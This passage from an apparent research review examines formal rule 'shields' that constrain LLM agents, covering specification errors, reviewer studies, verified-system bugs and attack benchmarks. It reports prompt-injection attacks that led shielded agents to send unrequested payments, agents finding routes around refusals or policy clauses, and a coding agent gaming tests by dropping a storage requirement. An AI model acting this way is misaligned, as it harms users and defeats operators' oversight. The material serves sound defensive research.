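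Other critics of the proposals stress how much a specification would have to contain. To prove that a DNA sequence cannot harm anyone, a verifier would need a precise definition of harm and a model of what the sequence does inside a human body, and biologists can't yet supply either. Supporters reply that they mostly have narrower guarantees in mind, such as that nobody can log into a machine without the right credentials, or that a synthesiser cannot make certain listed pathogens. A rule about which booking calls may run is similarly narrow, but a policy clause forbidding "harmful" messages raises the critics' problem again because it requires a precise definition of harm.

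Supporters also expect AI to do the formalising. Bridge engineers, for example, already follow detailed design rules, which AI could translate into a formal language. A design could then come with a certificate that it obeys the rules, which anyone could check without trusting the designer. Sceptics answer that such rules work because the people following them want the bridge to stand, and that a designer who wanted it to collapse could probably satisfy every rule and still make it collapse.

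This exchange matters for shields because the agent may be under similar pressure. An ordinary customer-service conversation might never reach a particular gap in the specification, but an attacker who controls part of what the agent reads will look for one. A capable agent may also look for one just to complete its task, as when Claude Opus 4.5 found the route around the basic-economy clause. Tests on ordinary traffic therefore tend to understate how much an under-restrictive error matters, although they understate the faults of an unshielded agent for the same reason.

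AI has since made proofs much easier to produce. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, describe one example. Boris Cherny, who leads the coding tool Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise the company's toolkit for building agents. A couple of short prompts led to 16 proposed code changes that fixed bugs, including errors in the timing of concurrent operations. Tolmach and Klaus welcome the result but argue that the bottleneck has moved to specification and modelling. The sceptics had expected roughly this. They granted that AI would help with proving but doubted that it would soon help as much with the earlier steps.

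One example comes from FaithformBench, which gave a translation model the deliberately false step "3^*x* = 5, so 3^(*x*+2) = 51". The correct value is 45, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. The model wrote a formal version in which *x* had to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^*x* = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable. FaithformBench found this kind of silent change in every fine-tuned translator it tested, and it was worst in those that were best at translating correct statements. An inert rule in a shield fails in a similar way, since everything the agent does satisfies a prohibition whose condition can never hold.

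In another test, researchers asked Claude for a formal description of how etcd, a widely used data store, implements the Raft protocol for keeping servers in agreement. Claude returned essentially the description in the appendix of the original Raft paper. Claude's version passed every check but had little to do with etcd. A policy translator could fail in the same way by writing down what airlines usually require instead of what this airline's policy requires.

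Making proofs easier to produce matters less for shields than for ordinary software. FORGE's guarantee covers any set of rules, so a new policy doesn't need a new proof of enforcement. For shields, AI has instead made it easier to draft the specification, which is the step where mistranslation arises.

### Whether people can read a specification

Supporters of formal specifications often assume that people can inspect them. Two groups have tested this assumption for temporal logic, a family of notations for rules about what must be true over time.

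Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues began the study in *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) after a roboticist introduced linear temporal logic to a research audience and made a mistake that neither the speaker nor most of the audience noticed. They surveyed 90 students on a university logic course, 57 students on the next year's course, and then 29 researchers who already knew the notation. Finally, they recorded 11 students reasoning aloud. For some questions, participants translated a formula into English, such as "not F(not *x*)", which means that *x* is always true (F means "at least once"). For others, they translated an English sentence into logic. In the later rounds, they also judged whether a formula was true of a given sequence of events.

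Students and researchers made similar errors, and errors occurred in all three tasks. The most common source of error was translating English into logic, as someone writing a specification must. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, summarise the same study as finding that participants tended to do well at translating logic into English. This is mildly encouraging for shields, because it suggests that reading a rule back into English, as a reviewer would, is easier than writing it.

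Siu and colleagues' own experiment is less encouraging. They asked 62 adults to judge specifications written in signal temporal logic, which adds numerical quantities and time limits. Each participant saw 30 cases from a game of capture the flag on a grid, each with a starting position and a specification restricting the blue team's movements. Participants had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win the game for blue. If not, they had to say whether no plan could meet the specification or some permitted plan would lose.

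On average, participants answered 45% of the cases correctly, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among the three answers would score about 33%, while answering "valid" every time would score about 50%, because half of the specifications were valid. Participants leaned towards "valid", so they usually judged valid specifications correctly but usually misjudged those that allowed blue to lose. A specification that allows a losing plan resembles an under-restrictive error, so in this experiment people were bad at spotting the kind of fault that makes a shield unsafe.

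Rewriting the formulas as indented English text or as decision trees made no significant difference to accuracy. Familiarity with formal methods was significantly correlated with accuracy, but the correlation was modest (0.28), and only 13 participants counted as familiar. Participants were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Before running the experiment, Siu and colleagues had reviewed 25 earlier papers that claimed formal specifications were interpretable, and found that none had tested the claim on people other than the authors.

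Neither study asked anyone to compare rules with a policy document, so these figures don't estimate how often a reviewer would catch a mistranslation. Participants instead had to work out the consequences of a nested formula of 17 to 49 symbols on a map, and most were not specialists. A NOMOS rule has one predicate and a list of tools, and the reviewer can put it next to the clause it came from.

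One earlier result that Siu and colleagues cite does apply to simple rules. In experiments with computer scientists trained in the specification language Z, Vinter and colleagues found that when a specification referred to real-world things, people reasoned from what they knew about those things instead of from the logic. Shield predicates have names such as `recipient_unknown`, which make the same mistake easy. A reader who trusts the name will not notice that the predicate checks an argument the email tool doesn't have.

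### Finding errors by other means

Besides reading the rules, reviewers can use a program to list every tool that changes a record and report which ones no confirmation rule covers. For the NOMOS retail rules, this check would have found the unguarded tool for changing a customer's stored address. No comparable query lists what a network will do, so testers have to sample its behaviour. Compliance with one wording of a request is limited evidence that the network will comply with another.

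A deterministic rule also gives the same verdict whenever it receives the same facts, so a test result remains valid until someone edits the rule or the code that supplies the facts. An agent's output can differ between two runs of the same conversation, and a new version of the model may invalidate all earlier results. When reviewers find a faulty rule, they can correct it and see exactly which calls change from blocked to allowed, whereas retraining a model does not produce such a list.

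For short, deterministic specifications, then, the third premise is mostly false. It keeps some force in three situations:

- *Omitted clauses.* A reviewer has to start from the policy to notice these, and may share the translator's blind spots.
- *Predicates that a language model judges.* If a rule depends on a model deciding whether a message reveals a reason, testing that predicate means testing a network again.
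- *Size.* De Millo and colleagues pointed out that the specifications of real systems are often about as large as the systems themselves, and can change daily. The payroll of the French national railway needed more than 3,000 pay rates. A shield with thousands of interacting rules might be no easier to review than ordinary software, though still easier to query than a network.

### Bugs in verified distributed systems

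*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep copies of data consistent across several servers and have machine-checked proofs. Over more than eight months, the researchers read the code and specifications, wrote test cases, and subjected the systems to lost packets, duplicated packets and disk errors.

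| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | It did not require the server to ignore duplicate requests |
| Verification tools | 3 | One tool reported success after the prover had crashed |
| Shim layer, which connects the verified code to the network and disk | 11 | A crash at the wrong moment lost stored data |
| Verified protocol logic | 0 | |

Both specification bugs have counterparts in shields. IronFleet's server carried out each request only once even if the network delivered it twice, but its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the altered server still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known of the omission and did not understand the consistency property to include this behaviour. Two competent readers disagreed about what the requirement meant, as with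 the airline's confirmation clause. In a sample program for Chapar, a check inside a branch repeated the condition for entering that branch, so it could never fail, just as an inert rule can never block an action. Neither mistake made the existing servers misbehave, but both would have let a faulty program pass.

For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues sampled a year of bug reports from four widely used unverified systems. Of 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocol logic, and each system had at least one of these. The researchers warn against comparing total bug counts, because the unverified systems are larger, have many more features and users, and were examined differently. They also urge care in generalising from three verified systems.

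Both sides in the wider dispute have used the study. In *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a message to a system-safety mailing list, Jones (2017) quoted the passage about the 16 bugs. Faria (2017) replied under the same title the next day, adding the passages that locate the bugs at the edges of the verified code and report none in the protocols. Jones answered that the comparison should be with systems checked by other techniques, and asked which technique produces the most reliable software for a given amount of resources.

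Each of them was quoting accurately. A sceptic can point out that software with a machine-checked proof still lost data and crashed, and that every failure involved something the proof didn't cover. A defender can reply that the verified part had no known bugs, even though it implements protocols that programmers often get wrong. The third premise depends on the answer to Jones's question, which the study wasn't designed to address.

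Even so, the distribution of the bugs counts against the premise. They occurred in components that were typically a few hundred lines long, a tiny share of everything the proofs assumed, so reviewers would know where to look. A testing kit that Fonseca and colleagues built for those components detected 13 of the 16 bugs. They also explain that the verified parts did so well because a verified component can violate an intended property only if the developers make a mistake in the code and a matching mistake in the specification or the verifier. That protection is strongest when the two mistakes are independent, the condition De Millo and colleagues had set in 1979.

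The study also suggests that verification moves trust into more than the specification. Eleven of the bugs were in the shim layer, whose nearest equivalents in a shielded agent are the code that intercepts calls and the code that records facts. The small number of specification bugs should not reassure builders of shields much, because the systems studied implement well-studied protocols with established formal definitions, whereas a customer-service policy is ordinary prose.

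### Whether the label "verified" lowers scrutiny

Critics also argue that a proof can leave people worse off because they stop checking. If so, a shield could reduce assurance rather than just move it. De Millo and colleagues called this the Titanic effect: the more firmly designers believe that a system cannot fail, the worse its failure will be, because they have removed the redundancy that would have contained it. They imagined a programmer who receives the message "VERIFIED" and still doesn't know the limits within which the program will work.

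Their one example was Euclid, a programming language intended for verification. Its designers had written that they made no special provision for handling exceptions because they expected all Euclid programs to be verified. That design decision fits the charge, but the example doesn't document any accident that resulted from it, and a single case cannot establish how common the attitude was.

Smith considered it "somewhere between misleading and immoral" to call these proofs demonstrations of correctness. He proposed the term "relative consistency" instead, because they establish only that a program and a specification agree. Reports about shields have the same ambiguity. For example, *SOTERIA*'s 100% conformance figure refers to the specifications, but a hurried reader could easily take it to mean that the agent always followed the airline's policy.

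More recent findings are indirect evidence on whether a "verified" label makes people careless. Siu and colleagues' participants tended to accept faulty specifications and were overconfident, but nobody had told them the specifications were verified. Fonseca and colleagues found that a fault in IronFleet's tools could make any program appear to pass, even one that asserted a falsehood, with no warning and little change in how long the process took. They thought this could mislead an unsuspecting developer. Their finding shows that the label can be wrong, but it doesn't show that the label makes people careless.

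A direct test would give two groups of reviewers the same policy and the same faulty rules, tell only one group that the shield had been formally verified, and compare how many planted errors each group found. Until someone runs such a test, the charge is plausible but not established. Formalisation may also have the opposite effect, since in both Smith's account of attempted proofs and Cherny's 16 bug fixes it led people to errors they had missed. Scrutiny could therefore rise while a team is writing the rules and fall once the shield is in service.

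## The case that a relative guarantee still leaves fewer ways to fail

A defender of shields can accept that every proof depends on the specification and still dispute the claim that verification only moves trust. A specification with mistakes in it usually forbids much of what the policy forbids, and a working shield stops all of that. Any remaining violation must be one that the specification allows by mistake.

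### Deriving the gap

A run is one whole session, from the first message to the last. Let *N* be the set of runs that the written policy permits. The earlier definition of *S* covered single actions with their histories. For whole runs, let *S* be the set of runs in which the specification permits every executed action.

Without a shield, the agent may produce any run that its tools make possible, so a violation can be any such run outside *N*. If the shield intercepts every relevant call and works from accurate facts, only runs in *S* can occur. Hence:

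{violations with the shield} ⊆ *S* \ *N* ⊆ {all runs outside *N*}

The gap is now a set of whole runs, *S* \ *N*. The first inclusion follows from the enforcement guarantee and the second from the definitions. Neither depends on the specification being correct. A very bad translation might leave every forbidden run in *S*, and the shield would then prevent none of them. But no mistake in the rules can give the agent a new tool or a new way to use one.

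By the same reasoning, the most harmful run in the gap cannot do more damage than the most harmful forbidden run, which matters when an attacker chooses the run. But this limit is only useful if the specification rules out the runs the attacker wants most.

Prohibitions also fail separately. If *S*₁, *S*₂ and so on are the sets of runs that each rule permits, the specification permits only the runs that all of them permit:

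*S* = *S*₁ ∩ *S*₂ ∩ … ∩ *S*ₖ

Deleting one rule adds to *S* only the runs that no other rule blocks. For example, the NOMOS retail specification had no rule about where refunds may go, but this omission did not affect its rule against returning undelivered orders.

This separation depends on how a shield combines its rules. In FORGE, a single denial blocks an action even if another rule allows it. In *Tether*, Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) describe a shield for coding agents. The shield is written in Lean, a programming language that also checks mathematical proofs. They used Lean to prove several properties of how the shield combines rules, including that the order of the rules makes no difference. *SHIELDAGENT*'s weighted rules do not provide this separation.

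Rules that fail separately may still share a predicate. The rule requiring the customer's confirmation accounted for 61% of the 226 calls that the NOMOS shield refused in the airline tests and 84% of the 208 it refused in retail. If that rule's predicate accepted any message containing "yes", most of the protection would disappear at once, even with every rule still in place.

### Duties and contradictory rules

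The derivation shows where violations can occur. To conclude that a refusal never causes one, a defender must also assume that the policy contains only prohibitions. An agent breaks a prohibition by doing something, so stopping it from acting is safe. But if the policy also imposes duties, a refusal can cause a violation by leaving a required action undone.

The airline policy contains such a duty. The agent must transfer a customer to a human if the customer wants to cancel a booking and has already flown part of it. The frontier model's compilation of this policy included the rule, described earlier, that guarded all 14 of the agent's tools and could never be satisfied. If NOMOS had not removed that rule, it would have blocked the transfer too, and the shield would have caused an agent that was trying to do its duty to breach the policy. In the set notation, the refusal turns a run in *N*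 into a run in *S* \ *N*, although the inclusions above remain true.

Translators can turn some duties into prohibitions. The duty to obtain a "yes" becomes a ban on changing a record without one, which a shield can enforce by blocking the change until the "yes" arrives. A duty to transfer the customer has no later action to block, so a shield that only blocks actions cannot enforce it. The specification can at most leave the transfer tool unrestricted.

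Rules can also contradict each other. Suppose one retail rule allows a tool only for pending orders and another allows it only for delivered ones. No order is both, so a shield that enforces both rules never lets the tool run. NOMOS avoids this by detaching both rules from the tool when it finds the conflict. A mistaken rule can therefore disable a correct one, and the calls that the correct rule would have blocked are added to the gap. If the written policy itself demands and forbids the same action in some situation, every run that reaches that situation violates the policy, regardless of the specification.

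### Violations with and without the NOMOS shield

Yu and colleagues ran the same simulated conversations with and without their shield and counted violations among the calls that changed a record. To avoid grading the shield by its own rules, they scored both conditions with the separate hand-written rule set, which covers 16 airline clauses and 11 retail clauses.

| | Airline, no shield | Airline, shield | Retail, no shield | Retail, shield |
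|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 250 | 250 | 456 | 456 |
| Record-changing calls executed | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
| Calls in violation | 234 | 3 | 188 | 40 |
| Violation rate | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Rate if one "yes" covers several announced changes | 36.8% | 2.6% | 13.6% | 5.3% |

The violation rate fell about 26-fold for the airline and 4.5-fold for retail. Under the more lenient reading of the confirmation clause, it fell 14-fold and 2.6-fold. The shielded agent's retail violation rate differed little between the two readings because few of the violations the shield missed involved a second change on a single "yes".

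The airline agent made only a third as many changes with the shield. It broke fewer rules partly by doing less, since two-thirds of its unshielded changes were violations. A better test is the share of conversations that ended with the task completed and no scored clause broken, which rose from 32.4% to 47.6% for the airline. In retail, where the number of changes barely moved, the share rose from 41.0% to 47.8%, but the lenient reading puts the unshielded figure at 47.1%, which removes nearly all of the gain.

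The same ten airline rules also worked with a second model, Llama 3.3 70B, which played both the agent and the customer. Violations fell from 359 of 413 calls to 2 of 28. The shield refused 250 attempts in 250 conversations, so the agent made very few changes of any kind, and the remaining 7.1% violation rate is a rough estimate.

By the derivation, any violations that get through should lie in the gap, and nearly all of them did. All three airline violations concerned one clause about baggage charges. Of the 40 in retail, 21 fell under the omitted clauses on refunds and exchanges, and 13 occurred because the confirmation rule did not cover the address tool. Five more fell under a requirement to look up the order first, which the compiler had also missed. The last was a call to change the items in an order. The compiled rules block this call when Yu and colleagues replay the conversation,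 but the live shield let it through. This was a failure to enforce the specification, which is the one kind of failure an enforcement proof is supposed to rule out. NOMOS has no such proof.

The true gap is larger than these counts, because the hand-written rules do not cover the whole policy either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reviewed its sample of 160 calls again, this time against the full policy, and objected to 14 that the hand-written rules had allowed, for reasons such as a changed destination or a price the agent had not recalculated. Some of the 14 may be false alarms, given Claude's factual errors.

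### What a faulty specification still prevents

The NOMOS results compare a shield with no shield. The attack tests in AgentDojo also let us compare a faulty specification with a repaired one. Yu and colleagues compiled policies for three assistants, both with and without their check for inert rules. The table gives the share of tests in which the attacker succeeded, as scored by the benchmark.

| Assistant | No shield | Specification with inert rules | Repaired specification |
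|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace messaging | 70.5% | 14.3% | 0.0% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 5.7% | 3.6% |
| Office | 7.3% | 7.7% | 0.0% |

The messaging assistant gives the cleanest comparison because its two specifications differ only in the repair. Even the faulty version prevented about four-fifths of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. All 15 that still succeeded used a tool whose rule had no effect, as expected from the derivation. The repair stopped them, but it also blocked much of the assistant's legitimate work.

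In the office setting, the faulty specification had no measurable protective effect, because the attackers' goals required the tools whose rules had no effect. Both specifications were wrong in the same way, but one gave most of the available protection and the office one gave none. The number of faulty rules would not have predicted this difference, which depended on whether the faults affected the tools that attackers used. For the office and travel assistants, the two specifications also came from separate extractions, so chance differences in the model's output account for part of the change.

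### How much of a policy a shield can cover

Even a good translation leaves a gap where a clause cannot be expressed as a formal rule. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, estimated how common such clauses are. They reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent safety and security and found that 85% did not state requirements precisely enough to verify. From the rest, they took the airline policy in τ²-bench and the policy of CAR-bench, a test of in-car voice assistants. They also used language models, partly through an automated hazard analysis, to generate a policy for MedAgentBench, which tests an assistant for electronic medical records.

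Removing sentences that only give information or do not concern the agent's behaviour left 126 requirements. The researchers judged that ordinary program code could enforce 93 of them, or 74%.

| Policy | Requirements | Enforceable in code |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 51 | 42 |
| In-car assistant | 18 | 17 |
| Medical records | 57 | 34 |

All but five of the 93 needed only simple measures, most often a check on a tool call's arguments before the call runs. The other five required rules about the order of events or tracking where information flows. The remaining 33 requirements mostly concerned tone, invented information, the order of steps in a conversation, and matters of judgement, such as whether a customer has "explicitly" asked for compensation. Hong and colleagues point out that an operator can sometimes make such a clause enforceable by rewriting it. For example, the shield could block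 compensation until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". This rule is clear, but it would also refuse a customer who used any other wording to ask for compensation.

The 74% is a share of requirements and is weak evidence of the share of violations, since one unenforceable clause might account for more violations than ten enforceable ones. It also comes from only three policies, one of them synthetic. Hong and colleagues consider it conservative because other engineers might find ways to enforce more requirements.

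They then wrote checks by hand for the enforceable requirements and ran agents with and without those checks. In the medical case, 23 of the 34 requirements were enforceable, and the others were not, mainly because they needed a doctor's knowledge. The agent's prompt included the written policy in both conditions.

| Test | Model | Runs with a violation, no shield | Task success without and with the shield |
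|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% → 48% |
| Airline | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% → 70% |
| In-car assistant | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% → 72% |
| Medical records | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% → 67% |
| Medical records, hostile user | GPT-5 | 62% | not measured |

When the medical agent had to build its own web requests instead of using dedicated tools, the violation figures rose to 39%, and to 78% with a hostile user. Task success went up in every comparison. The in-car gain and the medical gain over the agent with dedicated tools were statistically significant, but neither airline gain was.

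With the shield, the violation rate was zero in every test by construction, because Hong and colleagues counted a call as a violation only if their own checks would refuse it. If a check misstated its requirement, the forbidden calls it allowed would not have counted. The zeros therefore show that the shield enforces its rules, but give no information about whether those rules match the policy. The figures without the shield are more useful, because they show how often a prompt alone failed to enforce requirements that simple code could have enforced.

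CAR-bench measures policy compliance independently of Hong and colleagues' checks, partly by using a language model as judge. The compliance score rose from 0.83 to 0.97 with the shield. This is better evidence that the rules captured what the policy meant, at least for a short policy that the researchers translated themselves. The remaining 0.03 could come from the one requirement they could not enforce, faults in the checks, or mistakes by the judge.

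### When blocked agents find another way

The derivation is about which violations are possible, but operators care more about how many occur. A smaller set of possible violations guarantees fewer actual violations only if the agent behaves the same way with the shield as without it. When the shield blocks an action, however, the agent receives an error message and tries something else, which may be an action that the intended policy prohibits but the mistranslated one allows.

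Suppose that of 1,000 runs without a shield, 100 would violate the policy. The shield blocks 80 of these, and the other 20 lie in the gap. Because of over-restrictive errors, it also blocks 200 legitimate runs. Let *r* be the share of the 80 that end up in the gap after a refusal, and *q* the share of the 200 that do. Then:

violations with the shield = 20 + 80*r* + 200*q*

| Situation | Already in the gap | From blocked violations | From blocked legitimate runs | Total |
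|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 20 | 80 (not blocked) | 0 | 100 |
| Shield, behaviour unchanged | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Shield, *r* = 25%, *q* = 10% | 20 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| Shield, *r* = 60%, *q* = 20% | 20 | 48 | 40 | 108 |

In the last row, the shield increased the number of violations, even though it reduced the kinds that occurred. The derivation still holds because all 108 violations lie in the gap.

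The illustration counts one violation per run and treats all violations as equally bad. On those terms, the shield does net harm when 200*q* is greater than 80(1 − *r*), that is, when blocking legitimate runs creates more violations than the shield prevents. If it blocked no legitimate runs, the total could not exceed 100, even if the agent found another route to every blocked violation. At *r* = 60%, the total would be 68. Rules that are too strict can thus make a shield less safe as well as less useful, but only if they also have gaps that let some violations through.

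Rerouting can also turn out well. From reading their agents' conversations, Hong and colleagues suggest that task success rose because the error message explained what was wrong, so the agent tried a permitted alternative instead of finishing with the wrong result. In one of Yu and colleagues' airline conversations, a booking failed because of a formatting error, and the agent retried without asking the customer again. The shield refused the retry, and the agent apologised and passed the customer to a human. Neither the explanation nor the handover adds to *r* or *q*.

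#### Measured cases

Yu and colleagues report figures that allow a rough check for rerouting, though they did not set out to measure it. They replayed the compiled rules over the unshielded agent's conversations, which shows what would have got through if the agent had made the same calls with the shield running. For the airline, the rules refuse 228 of the 234 violating calls and let 6 through. For retail, they refuse 151 of 188 and let 37 through. When the shield was running and the agent could react to refusals, 3 violating calls got through for the airline and 40 for retail. So in ordinary customer service, refusals seem to have led to few extra violations that the compiled rules miss, at least among those the hand-written rules can detect. These counts exclude violations of clauses that the hand-written rules omit, as well as improper promises made in the chat.

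The attack tests are less reassuring. On the banking assistant, the attacker achieved its goal in 134 of 288 tests without the shield and in none with it. But in the 8 shielded tests mentioned earlier, the agent still sent a payment to a known payee on the attacker's orders. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, this happened in 11 of 140 tests, with payments totaling $41,250. Most of that came from a single case in which the user had only asked a question and the agent sent four payments of $10,000 each. The policy forbids changes that the user did not request, so these payments fall in the gap between the policy and its translation.

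The evidence does not establish that these payments were rerouting, with the agent switching to a payee that the shield would accept. Yu and colleagues do not report how often the unshielded agent made the same diversion, so the shield may not have caused any of them. In the first model's tests, the attacker told the agent to include the account number of one of the user's friends in a payment, and the agent could easily have mistaken that number for the payee's. Even if the shield caused all eight payments, they went to people the user already dealt with, and they are a much smaller problem than 134 successful attacks.

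In one case, a refusal did lead directly to a different wrong action. In an office-assistant test, a user asked the agent to delete file number 11. The shield refused, and the agent then deleted file number 1, which neither the user nor the attacker had requested. The shield allowed this because the user's request contained the numeral 1 as a list number, which the rule matched to the file's number. An over-restrictive error and an under-restrictive error combined to destroy a file, as in the 200*q* term of the illustration. This happened once in 560 attacked tests with that model, and no such deletion occurred in the shielded tests without an attack.

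#### Training against a faulty shield

Both models in these experiments first encountered the shield when the tests began, but an agent trained behind a shield would encounter it thousands of times. Reinforcement learning makes an agent more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. A refused call earns nothing by itself, whereas a forbidden call that the specification permits can complete the task and earn the full reward. Training would then teach the agent to use the gap without anyone intending it, and *r* and *q* would rise.

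How strongly this happens depends on whether the reward detects the violations that the shield misses. The benchmark's scoring is a plausible source of reward. It passed 239 retail conversations without the shield, 52 of which contained a violation, and 229 with the shield, 11 of which contained one. Training behind the shield would thus have rewarded far fewer violations, but nearly all of them would have been in the gap, and they could become more common as training went on. For the airline, the scoring passed 17 conversations with a violation without the shield and none with it. Airline violations usually leave the booking database in the wrong state, which the scoring detects, so there would have been no violations of the scored clauses to reinforce behind the shield.

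Neither Yu and colleagues nor Hong and colleagues trained an agent against their rules, and there seems to be no published experiment that trains a language-model agent behind a deliberately faulty usage-policy shield. The nearest evidence is an anecdote from software. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, recalls a coding agent that made a database six times faster by dropping the requirement to store data. The database still passed every test. The agent, working to improve its score, had found a shortcut that the tests did not rule out, as an agent might with a specification that is missing a clause. To measure this effect for shields, researchers could delete one rule from a sound specification, train one agent behind the intact version and another behind the faulty one, and compare how often each breaks the policy clause that the deleted rule enforced.

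Training could also make the agent careless about clauses that the shield does enforce, because a refused attempt carries little penalty. This would matter if the operator later removed a rule or moved the agent to a system with a weaker shield.

### Verification as one layer among several

Many people who work on formal methods for AI security now present verification as one layer of defence rather than a guarantee of safety. Safety engineers often compare such layers to slices of Swiss cheese with holes in different places, where an accident happens only if the holes line up. A proof can rule out mismatches between the specification and the shield's decisions, but no other failures.

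A second layer helps most when it fails for different reasons than the shield does. In the illustration, 100 of 1,000 runs would violate the policy, and 20 of those lie in the gap. If a second layer, such as a language model that reviews the agent's conduct, misses 30% of the violations in the gap, six remain. The 30% has to be the miss rate for violations that the shield lets through. A reviewer that catches 70% of all violations may catch a much smaller share of these, since clauses that are hard to formalise are often hard to judge as well.

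Tether shows how such layers divide the work. Sistla and colleagues run each command that a coding agent proposes in a disposable copy of the file system, record what it does, and keep the results only if the rules permit them. They label certain files as sensitive, and the label follows the data whenever the agent copies it. The agent may therefore upload a harmless status report, but if it first copies a confidential file over the report, the shield blocks the same upload command.

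Sistla and colleagues tested their system on two sets of recorded coding sessions containing 344 attacks in total. It blocked every attack within its scope and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless sessions in one set and 5.0% in the other. The scope excluded actions on systems that the recording could not follow, such as background services and databases, and attacks that work purely through meaning and break no rule about files or network traffic. Sistla and colleagues think no formal safeguard could stop the second kind of attack and still leave the agent useful. A reviewing model can at least assess the agent's goal, although an attacker may be able to mislead it with planted text.

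NVIDIA's OpenShell, which runs agents in sandboxes, also puts several barriers around them. A supervisor outside the sandbox checks outgoing requests and can allow an agent to read through a service while blocking it from writing. It also holds the real passwords and keys, and supplies them only after a request has passed the checks. If a faulty rule lets the agent look where it shouldn't, it still won't find credentials to steal. OpenShell's separate "policy prover" uses formal logic to verify which permissions a set of rules grants. *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents* (Watson, 2026) introduces this kind of reasoning for long-running agents whose permissions change over time.

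A proof about the permissions that a specification grants differs from a proof that the shield enforces them, and it can give some information about the gap. Suppose an operator revises the rules from *S*₁ to *S*₂ and a prover establishes that *S*₂ ⊆ *S*₁, so that the new rules permit nothing the old ones did not. It follows that

*S*₂ \ *N* ⊆ *S*₁ \ *N*

The revised specification does not allow any new actions that the written policy forbids, and the operator can know this without formalising the policy. It may still cause new breaches of duty, because a stricter specification can block something the agent is obliged to do.

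An author can also choose a set of runs that must never happen and prove that *S* contains none of them. Tether supports such proofs, and one of its examples is a rule that the agent may not use the network after reading a sensitive file. This proof is also relative, but to the statement of what must never happen. That statement may be one line long, while the specification has dozens of rules, and a reviewer is more likely to get one line right.

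Layers protect less when the people or models behind them misread the policy in the same way. The compiled NOMOS rules and the hand-written rules shared a misreading of the basic-economy clause. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was given the whole policy, accepted three of the four cabin changes that the policy plainly permitted but rejected the fourth because of the same misreading.

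## The costs of rules that are too strict and rules that are too loose

Unlike the basic-economy clause, some clauses stay ambiguous even on the most careful reading, and whoever writes the specification still has to decide whether the shield should block an action or allow it. The choice depends on how likely the policy is to forbid the action, and on how much harm would come from wrongly blocking it or wrongly allowing it.

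### Putting a price on doubt

Let *p* be the probability that the written policy forbids an action, *B* the cost of blocking it wrongly, and *H* the cost of permitting it wrongly. Blocking is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so it costs (1 − *p*) × *B* on average, while permitting costs *p* × *H*. Blocking is therefore the cheaper choice when

*p* > *B* / (*B* + *H*)

Suppose that wrongly blocking a change to a customer's account costs 20 in staff time and goodwill, and wrongly permitting one costs 5,000. Blocking the change then has the lower expected cost if the probability that the clause forbids it is above 20/5,020, or about 0.4%. An author who sees even a 1% chance that the clause forbids the change should block it.

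This is a standard result in decision theory. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) uses the same formula to choose which alerts a company's security team should investigate. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) applies the rule to filtering malicious documents out of the material a language model retrieves. It credits the rule to Elkan and leaves the ratio *H*/*B* to the people who govern a deployment. Its illustrative ratios of 1 to 20 give thresholds from 50% down to about 5%. The ratio in the account example is 250. Two operators with the same doubt about the same clause can therefore reasonably choose opposite rules if their ratios differ.

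Even with a threshold as low as 0.4%, the costs of blocking add up when a rule applies to many calls. A rule that blocks 300 legitimate changes to stop one forbidden change costs 6,000 and saves 5,000. This agrees with the formula, since one forbidden call in 301 is 0.33%, just below the threshold. At these costs, a rule breaks even when it blocks 250 legitimate calls for each forbidden one.

The number of calls has a different effect when the doubt is about what a clause means, because all 300 calls are then permitted or forbidden together. If there is a 1% chance that the clause forbids them, permitting them all has an expected cost of 15,000 and blocking them all has an expected cost of 5,940. Blocking is still better, but the operator might bear that cost every month when whoever drafted the policy could settle the doubt in one conversation. An ambiguous clause that covers many calls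 is therefore worth clarifying before anyone compiles it.

*B* also depends on whether a blocked customer can still proceed. If the shield requires a second "yes" for a second change, the customer can quickly give it, so the stricter reading of the confirmation clause does little harm even if it is probably wrong. But a customer who is refused a cabin upgrade can't say anything that would satisfy the rule.

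The shield could instead refer doubtful actions to a person. If a referral costs 5 and the reviewer is always right, referring beats both blocking and permitting whenever *p* is between 0.1% and 75%. But *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who becomes less reliable as referrals accumulate, so the best threshold depends on how many actions the system has already referred. In the account example with *p* at 1%, blocking costs about 20 on average. Referral to a reviewer who misses a share *m* of the forbidden actions costs 5 + 50*m*, so blocking costs less once the reviewer misses more than about 30% of them.

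### When refusing is not the safe choice

When *H* is far above *B*, the formula seems to support a common assumption in computer security, that refusing is the safe way to fail. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder included "fail-safe defaults" in their design principles for secure systems, advising designers to grant access only on explicit permission. In *Is ‘deny access’ a valid ‘fail-safe default’ principle for building security*, Massacci argues that the principle tacitly assumes people use the system to obtain information. If Alice asks for more access and the system refuses, she keeps the access she had and is no worse off. But when software controls physical objects, a refusal can leave a dangerous process running.

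Massacci's main example is the Ethiopian Airlines crash of March 2019, in which the pilots tried to regain control from the aircraft's anti-stall software. Nine seconds later the software, acting on faulty sensor readings, pushed the aircraft into a dive. Massacci describes this as a denied request for control. That is an analogy, since the software had no rule about the pilots' permissions, but it shows that a refusal is unsafe when it leaves a dangerous situation in place.

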